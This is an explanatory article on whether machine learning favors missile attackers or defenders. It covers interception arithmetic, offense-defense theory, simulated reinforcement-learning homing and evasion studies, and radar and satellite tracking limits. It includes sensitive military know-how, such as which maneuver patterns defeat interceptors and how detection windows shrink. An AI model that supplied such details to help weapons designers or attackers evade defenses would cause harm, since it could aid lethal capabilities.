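# Does AI-enabled interception favor offense or defense in missile and space warfare?

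## What does it mean for a weapon to favor offense or defense?

Missile defense means finding missiles in flight and destroying them before they land. Armed forces track incoming missiles with radars and satellites, destroy them with interceptors (missiles or smaller kill vehicles), and use a command network to connect the sensors to the interceptors. Engineers are now adding machine learning to all three, and the United States is counting on it for Golden Dome, the national missile shield it began by executive order in January 2025.

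Whether AI does more for the side that fires missiles or the side that shoots them down depends on how advantage is measured. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the offense-defense balance as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders, but this definition does not specify a measure. An air-defense officer counts the warheads that get through, a treasury official looks at the cost of each interception, and a nuclear strategist asks whether either side would gain by shooting first. The same improvement to an interceptor can reduce the number of warheads that get through and also give one side more reason to shoot first.

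### How the missiles fly

A ballistic missile's rocket engines burn for a few minutes, and then gravity sets its course, much like a thrown stone's. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), one with a range above 5,500 km, would take about 40 minutes to cover the 11,000 km from North Korea to Boston, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could stop a small North Korean attack.

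During the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes for today's ICBMs, the engines are burning, the exhaust is bright enough for satellites to detect, and the warhead is still attached to the rocket. The midcourse phase begins when the last engine stops. For 20 to 30 minutes the warhead coasts through space alongside the spent final stage, loose debris and any decoys the attacker has released. In the terminal phase, which starts at an altitude of about 100 km and lasts less than a minute, the warhead falls through the atmosphere to its target. Air drag slows a light balloon decoy much faster than a heavy warhead, so the simplest decoys stop working.

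Every phase of a missile's flight is difficult for the defender in some way. A boosting missile is easy to see, but it is usually over the attacker's territory, and the defender has very little time to intercept it. Midcourse allows more time, but decoys are a problem there because a balloon and a warhead follow the same path in a vacuum. Terminal defenses mostly avoid the decoy problem but must be close to whatever they protect.

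Range also matters because longer-range missiles fly faster. The medium-range missiles that Iran has fired at Israel travel 1,000 to 2,000 km at about 3 km per second, while an ICBM moves at about 7 km per second, according to *Golden Dome* (Lamb 2026), a set of lecture slides by the physicist who chaired the American Physical Society's study. A good record against the slower missiles is therefore weak evidence of how well a defense would work against the faster ones.

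A rocket lifts a hypersonic glide vehicle and releases it, usually lower than it would release an ordinary warhead. The vehicle then glides through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on boost-glide weapons says that a glide vehicle travels no faster than a ballistic warhead. Unlike a ballistic warhead, though, it can turn. US sensors would probably see the booster launch, but defenders could not work out from the launch where the vehicle was going.

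Maneuvering has drawbacks for the attacker. *Tipping the Scales?*, by the Royal Air Force officer Matthew Smith, explains that a glide vehicle has no engine, so every turn slows it down and reduces its ability to survive. A glide vehicle also takes up room on the rocket. Russia's SS-19 missile can carry six ordinary nuclear warheads, but it reportedly carries only one Avangard, Russia's nuclear-armed glide vehicle.

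Cruise missiles are powered throughout their flight and stay inside the atmosphere. Most are slower than sound and take hours to cover a distance that a ballistic missile covers in minutes, but they fly low, where the curve of the Earth hides them from ground radar. Hypersonic cruise missiles use a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in a supersonic stream of air. Smith gives their typical speed as five to seven times that of sound, their altitude as 20 to 40 km, and their range as around 1,000 km, compared with more than 5,500 km for a glide vehicle.

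### The chain behind every interception

Defenders have to detect the launch, track the missile, distinguish the warhead from whatever travels with it, decide on a response, fire, home in on the target, and check the result. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), for example, does this with 44 interceptors in silos in Alaska and California. It is the only system now deployed to defend the continental United States against ICBMs.

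Infrared satellites and forward radars detect the launch within a minute. Large ground radars then track the threat cloud: the warhead plus its decoys and debris. If a discrimination radar is in the right place, it tries to distinguish the warhead from the rest. Fire control centers use these data to launch one or more interceptors toward the point where they expect the warhead to be. Each booster releases a kill vehicle 1.4 meters long, which observes the cloud with its own infrared sensor, selects an object and steers into its path. The kill vehicle carries no explosive and relies on the force of the collision. This method is called hit-to-kill, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on US ballistic missile defense describes it as the dominant one in modern American systems. Afterwards, the system uses ground radar and infrared sensors on satellites to try to confirm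 that the kill vehicle destroyed the object it selected. It is harder to confirm that the object was the warhead, and the satellite sensors were not designed to do so.

Because the links come in series, one weak link limits the whole system. If each of the six steps before the final check works 95 percent of the time, the whole sequence works about 74 percent of the time. If AI then makes homing perfect and changes nothing else, the figure rises to 77 percent. This is a toy calculation, but it is a reason to ask which link an AI result improves and whether that link was limiting the system.

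The interception chain has the least time in the boost phase. Lamb's slides allot 30 seconds to detecting a launch, 15 seconds to computing the trajectory, and 30 seconds to working out whether the object is an ICBM on an attack path, a test or a space launch. That leaves an interceptor 45 to 75 seconds to reach the missile. North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18 needs to burn for 158 seconds to reach Seattle. A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast might need only 100, which would leave the interceptor 25 seconds. Lamb concludes that such a system would need heavy automation, and regards that as a danger in itself.

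AI can help at nearly every step of an interception. It can combine data from several radars and satellites into one track of each object (sensor fusion), sort warheads from decoys, or steer the interceptor in its last seconds. It can also help with battle management, which means deciding which interceptors to fire at which targets, and when. US officials speak most openly about this last use. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in Golden Dome's command and control. The program manager, General Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can shift toward more automation as a threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the program but think people have said too little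 about this decision layer, which they consider the program's hardest problem. They argue that in a large raid, nobody will have time to approve each shot.

Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard defense system, and Patriot, the Army's ground-based one, have for decades been able to classify a track, recommend a shot and, in some modes, fire without waiting for an operator. They follow rules that people wrote in advance. For example, they classify an object as a ballistic missile if it has a certain speed, altitude and heading, and assign an interceptor to it if it will land inside the defended area. Networks can also link such systems without machine learning. Lieutenant General Collins of the US Missile Defense Agency described to Congress in 2026 how Aegis, Patriot and THAAD, an Army system that works at higher altitude than Patriot, fought Iran's missile raids as one network. Even the GMD kill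 vehicle, which picks its own target, compares its sensor data with pre-programmed information about how a warhead should look.

In machine learning, a program learns its rules through training instead of having engineers write them. Engineers can give it many labeled examples, such as simulated radar returns marked "warhead" or "debris", and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Reinforcement learning uses no labels. The program flies thousands of simulated interceptions, receives a score for each, and changes to raise its score. Learned rules can capture patterns that no engineer could spell out, but their mistakes are harder to trace than those of a written rule, and they tend to fail on inputs unlike the training examples. That tendency to fail is a serious limit for missile defense because an enemy won't provide its decoys for training.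 The American Physical Society's study group thinks the defense is unlikely to have detailed prior information about them.

Learning and autonomy are also different, though news coverage often confuses them. A Patriot battery in automatic mode fires without a human decision but doesn't use machine learning, while a learned classifier may only color a dot on an officer's screen.

### Counting what gets through

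The basic arithmetic of interception is short. Let *p* be the single-shot kill probability, the chance that one interceptor destroys the target it is fired at. The chance that it misses is 1 − *p*. If the defender fires *n* interceptors and each hits or misses independently of the others, the chance that all of them miss is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Leakage is the share of attacking warheads that get through. With a hit probability of *p* = 0.7 and two shots at each warhead, leakage is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9 percent. A third shot brings it to 2.7 percent and a fourth to 0.8 percent. Gains in accuracy also compound across shots. If better guidance raised *p* from 0.7 to 0.85, halving the chance of a miss, two shots would leave 2.25 percent, a quarter of the leakage at *p* = 0.7.

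For nuclear warheads, the average share intercepted is often the wrong measure of success. Wilkening (2000), in *A simple model for calculating ballistic missile defense effectiveness*, defines the defender's goal as a chosen probability that no warhead gets through, which is a much stricter standard. If each warhead has a 9 percent chance of getting through, the chance of stopping all ten in a salvo is 0.91¹⁰, or about 39 percent. Firing four interceptors at each warhead would raise that to about 92 percent and use 40 interceptors. According to the American Physical Society's study, the plan for GMD is to fire four or five interceptors at each object that the defense cannot rule out as a warhead, so its 44 interceptors would cover eight to eleven objects, including decoys.

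A defender can use fewer interceptors by firing, checking the result, and firing again only after a miss. Wilkening compares this "shoot-look-shoot" method with firing all the shots at once. With *p* = 0.7 and at most two shots, leakage is 9 percent either way, but shoot-look-shoot uses an average of 1.3 interceptors instead of 2. The method requires time for a second shot and a sensor that can tell a hit from a miss. The study group found in 2025 that the Pentagon had never tested GMD this way, and doubted that its sensors could reliably confirm a kill.

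The weak point in the formula is the word "independently". Some faults strike one interceptor, such as a thruster that jams. Others make every interceptor miss together: a wrong track, a flaw in the common design, a decoy that the whole system takes for the warhead. These are common-cause failures. Suppose there is a chance *c* of such a fault, and that otherwise each interceptor hits with probability *q*. Leakage is then

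*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)^*n*

and no number of extra shots can push it below *c*. Take *c* = 0.1, and set *q* at about 0.78 so that a single shot still succeeds 70 percent of the time. Two shots now leave 14 percent where the simple formula promised 9. Four leave 10 percent where it promised less than 1. A test program that fired one interceptor at a time could not tell the two cases apart, because the single-shot figure is the same in both.

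Wilkening's model avoids part of this error by separating the interceptor's kill probability from the probability that the defense detects, tracks and correctly classifies the warhead. AI could help or hurt the defense here. A better classifier makes a shared mistake less likely. But if every interceptor carries the same trained program, they will all tend to mistake the same decoy for a warhead, so firing more of them adds less protection than it would if their errors were independent.

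### The offense-defense balance and its critics

The wider concept comes from the study of war between states, and its classic statement is the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*. The dilemma is that what one state does to make itself safer often makes its neighbors less safe. They arm in response, and states that all wanted to be left alone end up in an arms race or a war. Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking or defending is easier, and on whether a state can tell its neighbors' defensive weapons from offensive ones.

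Jervis's word "easier" covers two separate questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival spends on attack. If less, it can restore its safety cheaply and the arms race dies down. The second is whether striking first gives an advantage, given the forces both sides already have. Some critics thought the offense-defense balance was too vague to measure. In response, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to beat $1 million of defenders, the balance is 3 to 1 and favors the defense. They treated the advantage of moving first as a separate concept.

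Missile specialists use a related measure, the cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of stopping one attacking missile divided by the cost of that missile. For this measure, a high number is bad for the defender.

Critics reply that a weapon is rarely offensive or defensive in itself. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said it depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Even anti-aircraft missiles, which seem defensive because they have to wait for enemy planes to come to them, can support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses covering its advancing troops. Smith also reviews the objection that nobody can be sure of a rival's intent, and the political scientist Keir Lieber's argument that scholars have overstated how far technology decides battles and how far beliefs about offense or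 defense drive what states do. Jervis granted that many weapons are ambiguous but thought some cases clear, such as a fortress, which cannot advance into enemy territory.

A more recent criticism is that the term has too many meanings. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several, including the temptation to attack, the extent of damage and the difficulty of the task. It concludes that asking which side the balance favors is probably not very useful, since the aim is to push it toward defense either way. That reasoning applies poorly to missiles, because a government choosing between interceptors, hardened silos and a treaty has to know what each dollar spent on interceptors buys, and nuclear powers do not agree that more missile defense is always better. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) offers a sounder response to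 the vagueness, which is to speak of *an* offense-defense balance for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of opponents.

### What happens when both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe also noticed that the older definitions assume the ratio of attack spending to defense spending needed for a successful attack stays fixed as budgets grow. If $3 million of attack just beats $1 million of defense, then $6 million should just beat $2 million. In practice the ratio can shift. Attackers can walk around a wall that covers half a border, so doubling its length far more than doubles its value. In their models of ground invasion and of hunting for software flaws, growth in spending on both sides helps the attacker at first, while there are gaps to exploit, and later helps the defender, who eventually covers everything.

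They doubt that missile defense follows this pattern. Their formula for the expected number of hits on a target, such as a warship, is

*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

where *A* is the number of attacking missiles, *D* the number of interceptors spread evenly among them, *P* the chance that one interceptor succeeds, and *Q* the chance that a surviving missile hits. The last factor is the leakage formula, with *D*/*A* interceptors per missile. Hold that ratio at two, with *P* = 0.7 and *Q* = 1. Ten missiles produce 0.9 hits on average, a hundred produce 9 and a thousand produce 90. The share that leaks never changes, but the damage grows with the size of the attack.

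By the same formula, keeping the average at one hit takes about 19 interceptors against 10 missiles and about 380 against 100, so an attack ten times larger requires twenty times as many interceptors. If *P* rises to 0.85, the numbers fall to about 12 and 240. Better accuracy reduces the number of interceptors needed at every size of attack, but that number still grows faster than the number of missiles.

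Garfinkel and Dafoe think it unlikely that a defender could stop every missile by filling the sky with interceptors, because the interceptors would interfere with and destroy one another. They find the idea more plausible for swarms of defensive drones, which can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. Their missile model treats a battle as a single exchange, and they have not examined in depth whether repeated salvos would change the result.

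In this formula, AI can raise *P*, or it can change *A* and *D* by making missiles, drones or interceptors cheaper to build and easier to operate in large numbers. Attackers can use AI in the second way as readily as defenders can.

### Engagement, campaign and nuclear balance

An engagement is a single encounter between an incoming missile and the interceptors sent against it. It is measured by kill probability and leakage, and most published AI results are about this level. A campaign is the whole war, over weeks or months, in which stockpiles, factories and the cost-exchange ratio matter as much as accuracy. A defender who stops nine missiles in ten can still lose a campaign by running out of interceptors before the attacker runs out of missiles.

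The nuclear balance depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to absorb a first strike and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Strategic stability exists when no nuclear state has an incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for more weapons. The Congressional Research Service uses the term "crisis instability" for the opposite condition in a crisis, in which each side believes it has to strike first and fast, so a war can begin that neither side planned.

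At this level, a defense can help the side that attacks first. Suppose a state has 100 warheads and its rival has a defense that can stop ten. If the state launches all 100, the defense hardly matters. But if the rival has already destroyed 90 of them in a counterforce strike, an attack aimed at the weapons themselves, the same defense could stop the remaining ten. The defense then protects the state that struck first, which is why Jervis classed the defense of cities as offensive between nuclear rivals who keep the peace by holding each other's cities at risk. According to the American Physical Society's study, a defense against nuclear-armed ICBMs gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, but rivals begin reacting to it immediately.

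## Can machine learning help an interceptor hit a maneuvering missile?

Better steering raises the single-shot kill probability in the leakage formula. That probability depends heavily on homing, the last few seconds of flight, when the interceptor steers by its own sensor. Homing suits reinforcement learning because the miss distance is a natural score for each simulated attempt.

### How an interceptor homes

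Proportional navigation is the most common steering rule for homing missiles. The interceptor's seeker, a radar or infrared sensor in its nose, measures the direction of the line of sight from the interceptor to the target. If that direction stays constant while the distance shrinks, the interceptor is on a collision course and needs no correction. If the line rotates, the interceptor accelerates sideways to cancel the rotation. It accelerates harder when the line rotates faster or the two are closing faster. The rule works well against a target that holds its course or turns steadily.

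A weaving target is much harder to hit because each correction takes time. The interceptor's seeker has to process its signal, the fins have to move, and the body has to swing to an angle to the airflow before the air pushes it sideways. If the target reverses direction during that delay, the interceptor is correcting for a turn that is already over. The largest misses come at intermediate weave rates. A slow weave gives the interceptor time to follow, and a very fast one hardly moves the target. At 4 g, ten weaves per second would shift it about a centimeter to either side. An interceptor that responds faster tends to miss by less.

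Gaudet (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* why hypersonic flight makes all of this worse. Thin air at high altitude gives the fins little to push against. Heating deforms the airframe and fins, so the interceptor responds differently than its designers' model predicts. The radome, the nose cone that covers the radar, bends the incoming signal slightly, by an amount that changes as the interceptor rotates. The guidance computer treats that change as movement by the target and commands a turn, which rotates the interceptor again and creates more false target movement.

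In Gaudet's simulation, the interceptor also has only about three to five seconds for homing. It flies at 2.3 to 2.6 km per second toward a target that approaches at 3 to 4 km per second from 20 to 25 km away. Hit-to-kill requires the interceptor to pass within 25 cm of its aim point.

### Three flight controllers

Gaudet, a research engineer at the University of Arizona, compared three versions of an interceptor's flight controller, the software that moves the fins to produce a commanded sideways acceleration. All three received their commands from the same proportional navigation rule, which involved no learning, so the study tests how well an interceptor carries out steering commands.

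Most deployed interceptors of this shape use the conventional controller, which applies fixed equations with settings that engineers have worked out in advance for a range of speeds, altitudes and angles. The learned-tuning controller keeps those equations but adds a neural network that adjusts the settings during flight. The fully learned controller replaces the equations with a network that moves the fins based on sensor readings and the difference between the ordered and actual acceleration.

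Gaudet trained both networks by reinforcement learning. Each simulated flight had a different set of aerodynamic errors and a different target maneuver, so the networks could not succeed by learning the behavior of one interceptor. The networks retain information from earlier in the same flight, which lets them adapt to the interceptor they are steering without further training. A fully learned controller without this memory hit the target only 6 percent of the time, even under ideal conditions.

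Gaudet ran 5,000 simulated engagements for each case and counted any miss of less than 25 cm as a hit. The baseline case has an evading target, a small radome distortion, and aerodynamic forces that differ from their expected values by up to 10 percent.

| Case | Conventional | Learned tuning | Fully learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal: no evasion, distortion or aerodynamic error | 100% | 100% | 100% |
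| Baseline, mixed maneuvers | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Baseline, steady turns only | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Baseline, weaving only | 47% | 65% | 95% |
| Baseline, irregular jinking only | 66% | 75% | 90% |
| Target able to turn twice as hard | 52% | 53% | 83% |
| Aerodynamic forces up to 40 percent off | 60% | 70% | 84% |
| Ten times the radome distortion | 11% | 15% | 27% |
| Weave of varying rhythm, not in training | 58% | 54% | 92% |
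| Abrupt full reversals, not in training | 42% | 47% | 70% |

Machine learning did not improve interception when the task was easy, and it barely helped against a steady turn. It helped most against weaving, where interceptors miss because they respond too slowly. Gaudet expects real attackers to weave or jink, because those maneuvers keep a missile close to the course to its own target.

The fully learned controller also did better on the two maneuvers that were missing from its training, although abrupt reversals still cut its success to 70 percent. Its success against weaves varied with their rate. At the rate that hurt the conventional controller most, the fully learned controller hit 88 percent of the time and the conventional one 24 percent. At a different rate, the fully learned controller fell to 63 percent and the conventional one hit 50 percent. The gap therefore depends partly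 on whether an attacker knows how quickly a particular interceptor responds.

### How many interceptors is that worth?

Gaudet converts these hit rates into numbers of missiles with an "interceptor ratio", the number of conventional interceptors needed to match one learned interceptor. In the baseline case the conventional interceptor misses 30 percent of the time and the learned one 5 percent. The ratio is the *n* for which 0.30^*n* = 0.05:

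*n* = log 0.05 / log 0.30 ≈ 2.5

This is the leakage formula solved for the number of shots, so it also assumes that each miss is independent of the others. Gaudet's results give reason to doubt that, because the conventional controller missed 2 percent of steady turns, 34 percent of jinks and 53 percent of weaves, and every interceptor fired at a weaving missile faces the same weave. If those maneuvers are equally likely, three conventional interceptors fired at the same target would all miss about 6 percent of the time, while the simple formula gives 2.7 percent. Matching one learned interceptor would then take more than three conventional ones. Against an enemy whose missiles always weave, Gaudet's ratio is 4.7.

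The ratio can also make a weak system look good. With ten times the radome distortion, it is 2.7, slightly better than in the baseline case, but the learned interceptor hits only 27 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of at least one hit would take ten learned interceptors or 26 conventional ones. Learning gets more out of an interceptor's hardware, but it can't make up for a poor sensor. A conventional interceptor with a good radome hits 70 percent of the time.

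### Estimating the target's motion

In these simulations, the guidance computer received the target's exact velocity relative to the interceptor. A real interceptor has to estimate that velocity from noisy measurements. Gaudet, Durant and Furfaro (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Target Jerk Estimation in Interceptor Homing Phase*, simulated similar engagements to find out how much this difference matters.

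The standard tool for tracking a target is a Kalman filter, a program that predicts where the target will be a moment later, compares the prediction with the next measurement, and corrects its estimate. The prediction depends on an assumption about how the target moves, which an evading target violates. Many interceptors use a more elaborate filter that applies several assumptions at once and gives more weight to those that fit the measurements. Gaudet and colleagues kept a standard filter and added a network that estimates how quickly the target's acceleration is changing from recent measurements.

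Against a mix of weaving and jinking targets, an interceptor with exact knowledge of the velocity hit 91 percent of the time. With the learned estimator it hit 62 percent, with the multiple-assumption filter 47 percent, and with the plain filter 40 percent. By the interceptor ratio, about 2.5 interceptors with the learned estimator match one with exact knowledge. This ratio is as large as the baseline advantage of the fully learned flight controller, so the 95 percent figure is best treated as an upper limit.

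Evasion reduced performance more than sensor noise did. The learned estimator reached 86 percent with noisy sensors and no evasion, and 79 percent with perfect sensors and an evading target. With neither noise nor evasion, all the filters reached 100 percent.

In one comparison, the learned estimator did worse than the plain filter, hitting 72 percent of the time against steady turns while the filter hit 83 percent. Gaudet and colleagues had left steady turns out of its training. They suggest that including them would probably have closed the gap, but might have reduced performance against harder maneuvers. Training only against complex evasion can therefore leave an interceptor less able than one with a plain filter to hit a missile making simple maneuvers.

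Certification is unsettled too. Engineers can prove that a conventional controller is stable, but only for a simplified, linear version of the flight physics. Gaudet argues that the proof means little at hypersonic speeds, where the physics is far from linear, and that designers already rely on mass simulation, which can test a learned controller as well. The existing proofs are weak, as Gaudet says, but a simulation only covers the conditions that somebody thought to include. Learned tuning is a compromise in which engineers limit how far the network moves the settings, so that the existing stability checks still apply. The improvement is smaller, with 80 percent hits in the baseline case instead of 95.

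### From simulation to real flight

Learned interceptors have flown outside a simulator, but only against much slower targets. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes an interceptor built at TU Delft in the Netherlands from a 2.9 kg hobby aircraft, a cheap camera and a small onboard computer. Its intended targets are long-range attack drones like the Iranian-designed Shahed, which are too cheap to justify shooting down with conventional missiles. A neural network uses a filtered estimate of the target's position from the camera to control the throttle and control surfaces directly. The team trained it in simulation through stages of increasing difficulty, varying the aircraft's properties by up to 30 percent so that errors in the simulator would matter less in flight.

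In simulation, where coming within 3 meters counted as an interception, the network intercepted 78 percent of hard-maneuvering targets. Proportional navigation intercepted 54 percent, and a simpler rule that always points the nose at the target intercepted 62 percent. However, the network had trained mostly on chases from behind. Its success rate fell from 83 percent in a tail chase to 47 percent when the target crossed at 45 degrees, where proportional navigation did better. Sensing mattered about as much as steering, since in the hardest stages proportional navigation with a flawless wide-angle camera slightly outperformed the network with a realistic one.

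The flight tests began with a virtual target that software drew into the camera image. The aircraft flew through a stationary virtual target in five of six attempts and came within 3 meters of a moving one in four of eight. The team then flew it against a real aircraft whose pilot tried to dodge, and counted three interceptions in six engagements. Both pilots took over at the last moment to prevent a collision. From video, van Hamersveld and colleagues estimated the closest distances at about 3, 6 and 8 meters, though they think the aircraft came closer in the last two cases. In one of the failures, the detector had locked onto a bird or another aircraft.

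Three successes in six attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about one in five to four in five. The team also flew only the learned controller, so the evidence that it outperforms proportional navigation comes only from simulation. The target flew at about 15 meters per second, and the interceptor's top speed was about 40 meters per second, slower than a Shahed. Gaudet's interceptor and target close on each other roughly a hundred times faster and have to meet within 25 cm. The Delft flights show that a network trained in simulation can steer a real interceptor, but they provide very little evidence about homing at hypersonic speed.

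### When the attacker learns too

The targets in Gaudet's simulations perform randomly chosen maneuvers and don't react to the interceptor. Researchers are also using reinforcement learning to train targets that react.

Chinese universities have published several studies of this kind for hypersonic weapons. An early example, *Intelligent Pursuit–Evasion Game Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Hypersonic Vehicles* (2023), reports that a learned program evaded an interceptor approaching head-on, the worst case for the attacker because its speed advantage helps least. The engagement was two-dimensional, and the interceptor used ordinary proportional navigation throughout.

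Niu, Zhou and Xiong (2025), in *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile*, used a more realistic simulation, though of a fighter aircraft. They trained three programs to fly an F-16: one turns the aircraft away from the missile, one keeps it flying away, and one makes violent turns when the missile is close. The missile flew at 800 to 1,400 meters per second, could turn at 40 to 50 g, and steered by a conventional form of proportional navigation. The aircraft escaped 80.89 percent of the time, and 85.06 percent when it detected the missile more than 8 km away, even though the missile was much faster and more agile. However, the aircraft had good information about the missile's position and velocity, and the missile never changed its tactics.

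It is doubtful that any of this has reached a deployed weapon. Osborn (2026), in *PRC Research on AI-Enabled “Intercept Avoid” Technologies For Hypersonic Missiles*, written for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, examines a 2022 proposal from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics to let a glide vehicle respond to interceptors in flight. Today's glide vehicles mostly follow maneuvers that engineers program before launch. Chinese state media have praised the DF-17, a deployed missile that carries a glide vehicle, for its growing ability to penetrate defenses. Osborn finds no proof that this ability comes from learned evasion, and expects neural networks to have reliability problems in such a weapon. Attackers can still make interception difficult without learning, as when a preprogrammed weave held Gaudet's conventional interceptor to 47 percent.

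The best evidence on what happens when both sides learn comes from small drones. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz, 2026) trained a drone carrying a net and an evading drone against each other, and ran 10,000 simulated chases for each pairing. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) repeated this with three pursuers. In both studies, the conventional pursuers used a form of proportional navigation, and the scripted evader simply moved away from pursuers and walls.

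| Share of chases ending in a catch | One pursuer, large arena | Three pursuers |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional pursuer, scripted evader | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| Conventional pursuer, learned evader | 49.2% | 20.0% |
| Learned pursuer, scripted evader | 34.0% | 88.1% |
| Learned pursuer, learned evader | 66.5% | 88.4% |

When only the evader learned, it did much better. When both sides learned, a single pursuer did about as well as it had before either side learned, while a team of three pursuers did better than before. One against one, the pursuer's learning therefore mainly offset the evader's gains.

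Several features of these experiments limit how well their results apply to missiles. Each drone had perfect information about the other's position and velocity, and the evader had to stay in a small central part of the arena. Many of the conventional pursuers' failures were crashes, and about 40 percent of runs ended in a crash when three of them chased the learned evader. Interceptors in open sky have no walls to hit. The pursuing drones could also miss, turn around and try again within a ten-second chase, while an interceptor closing at more than 5 km per second gets one pass. On the other hand, the drones were equally agile, while Gaudet's interceptor could turn about five times as hard as its target under the same conditions.

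The single learned pursuer also did poorly against a hovering drone, the easiest target. In the large arena, it caught the drone only 20.7 percent of the time, while proportional navigation caught it 97.5 percent of the time. Gavin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the learned pursuer had trained only against an opponent that was always trying to escape.

The choice of training opponents mattered even more in the three-pursuer study. Gavin and Bronz trained one team against a single scripted evader, and it caught the best learned evader 3.5 percent of the time. A team that trained only against the latest version of a learning evader caught that same evader 22.5 percent of the time. The team that trained against a growing pool of past opponents, with extra practice against the ones that beat it, caught it 88.4 percent of the time.

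That remedy may not work in every case. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, compared similar training methods for a drone that tries to keep another drone in its camera's view. With equal amounts of training, practicing against the latest opponent gave the best average results for both pursuer and evader. But against one fixed evader, a pursuer kept its target in view 73 percent of the time midway through training and only 54 percent at the end, because it had adapted to newer opponents. Tang and colleagues then tested both learned programs on real drones in a small indoor arena, completing ten flights without a crash. The pursuer kept the evader in view 64 percent of the time on average, but the experiment did not test whether the pursuer could catch the evader.

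In all three drone studies, each side trained against the opponent it would later meet, or a similar one. Armed forces will not have that advantage, so a defender has to guess which maneuvers an enemy's missiles will make and train on a wide enough range of them, and an attacker has to guess how the interceptor will respond. The defender's guess also has to remain valid until the interceptors get new software, while an attacker can change a preprogrammed maneuver between raids.

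## Can AI track glide vehicles and tell warheads from decoys?

Gaudet's homing simulations began with the interceptor 20 to 25 km from the right target. Before that point, radars, satellites and software have to find the missile, track it and, in space, distinguish the warhead from the objects flying beside it. Machine learning can improve the software but not what the sensors can measure. The curve of the Earth hides distant glide vehicles from ground radar, and in a vacuum a balloon decoy follows the same path as a warhead.

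### The radar horizon

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a radar on the ground cannot detect an object below its horizon. Picture a line that leaves the radar level with the ground and runs straight until it meets the object. That line, the Earth's radius *R* (6,371 km) and the line from the Earth's center to an object at height *h* form a right triangle, so the detection distance is

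*d* = √((*R* + *h*)² − *R*²) = √(2*Rh* + *h*²)

A ground radar's line of sight to a glide vehicle at an altitude of 30 km is √(2 × 6,371 × 30 + 30²), or about 620 km, where 6,371 km is Earth's radius. For a ballistic warhead at 1,000 km, it is about 3,700 km. Air bends radar waves slightly, which extends the distance for the glide vehicle to roughly 700 km, though hills can shorten it.

A glide vehicle moving at 2 km per second covers 620 km in a little over five minutes, and at 3 km per second in about three and a half. A ballistic warhead at 7 km per second takes almost nine minutes to cover 3,700 km. The defender can't use all of that time, because the interceptor needs some of it to reach its target. If an interceptor averages 1.5 km per second and has to meet the glide vehicle 100 km out, the defender has a little over three minutes to build a track, decide and fire when the vehicle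 is moving at 2 km per second, and less than two minutes when it is moving at 3 km per second.

Raising a radar extends its horizon, which better software cannot do. By the same formula, putting the radar on an aircraft at 10 km adds about 360 km to the detection distance. That gives the defender three more minutes against the slower vehicle, provided an aircraft is always in the air on the side the vehicle approaches from. A satellite at an altitude of 1,000 km has a horizon 3,700 km away in every direction.

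### Tracking from orbit

The United States has watched for missile launches from space since 1970. Its main warning satellites detect the hot exhaust of rocket engines from about 36,000 km up, where each one stays above the same part of the Earth. A glide vehicle has no exhaust after it leaves its booster and glows only because the air heats it. Brightness falls with the square of distance, so the same object looks about 1,300 times brighter from 1,000 km than from 36,000 km.

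*Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, explains that a satellite in low orbit can observe any one area for only about ten minutes at a time, so constant coverage takes a large constellation. The Pentagon's Space Development Agency plans at least 300 to 500 satellites, including those that only relay data, and has to replace each one after about five years. The planned cost through fiscal year 2029 is nearly $35 billion.

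A smaller program showed that satellites can track a hypersonic vehicle. The Missile Defense Agency's Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor (HBTSS) reached orbit in February 2024 as part of a group of six tracking satellites (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon launches six satellites to boost missile tracking capability*). That June, the agency's satellites tracked the first flight of its hypersonic test vehicle (Albon, 2024, *Missile Defense Agency satellites track first hypersonic launch*).

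The Space Development Agency's larger constellation, which includes a Tracking Layer of missile-tracking satellites, has had more trouble. Tranche 0, a demonstration batch with eight tracking satellites, was supposed to end with a test in which the satellites would spot a hypersonic weapon unprompted and send its track to the ground through relay satellites. GAO found that the agency scaled this back to several smaller demonstrations. The satellites did track a short-range ballistic missile through its whole flight, but an operator had to tell them when to record, and the raw data took several days to reach the ground. One contractor launched its satellites without the software for processing images on board, and the agency didn't load it onto the first of them until March 2025, nearly two years after launch.

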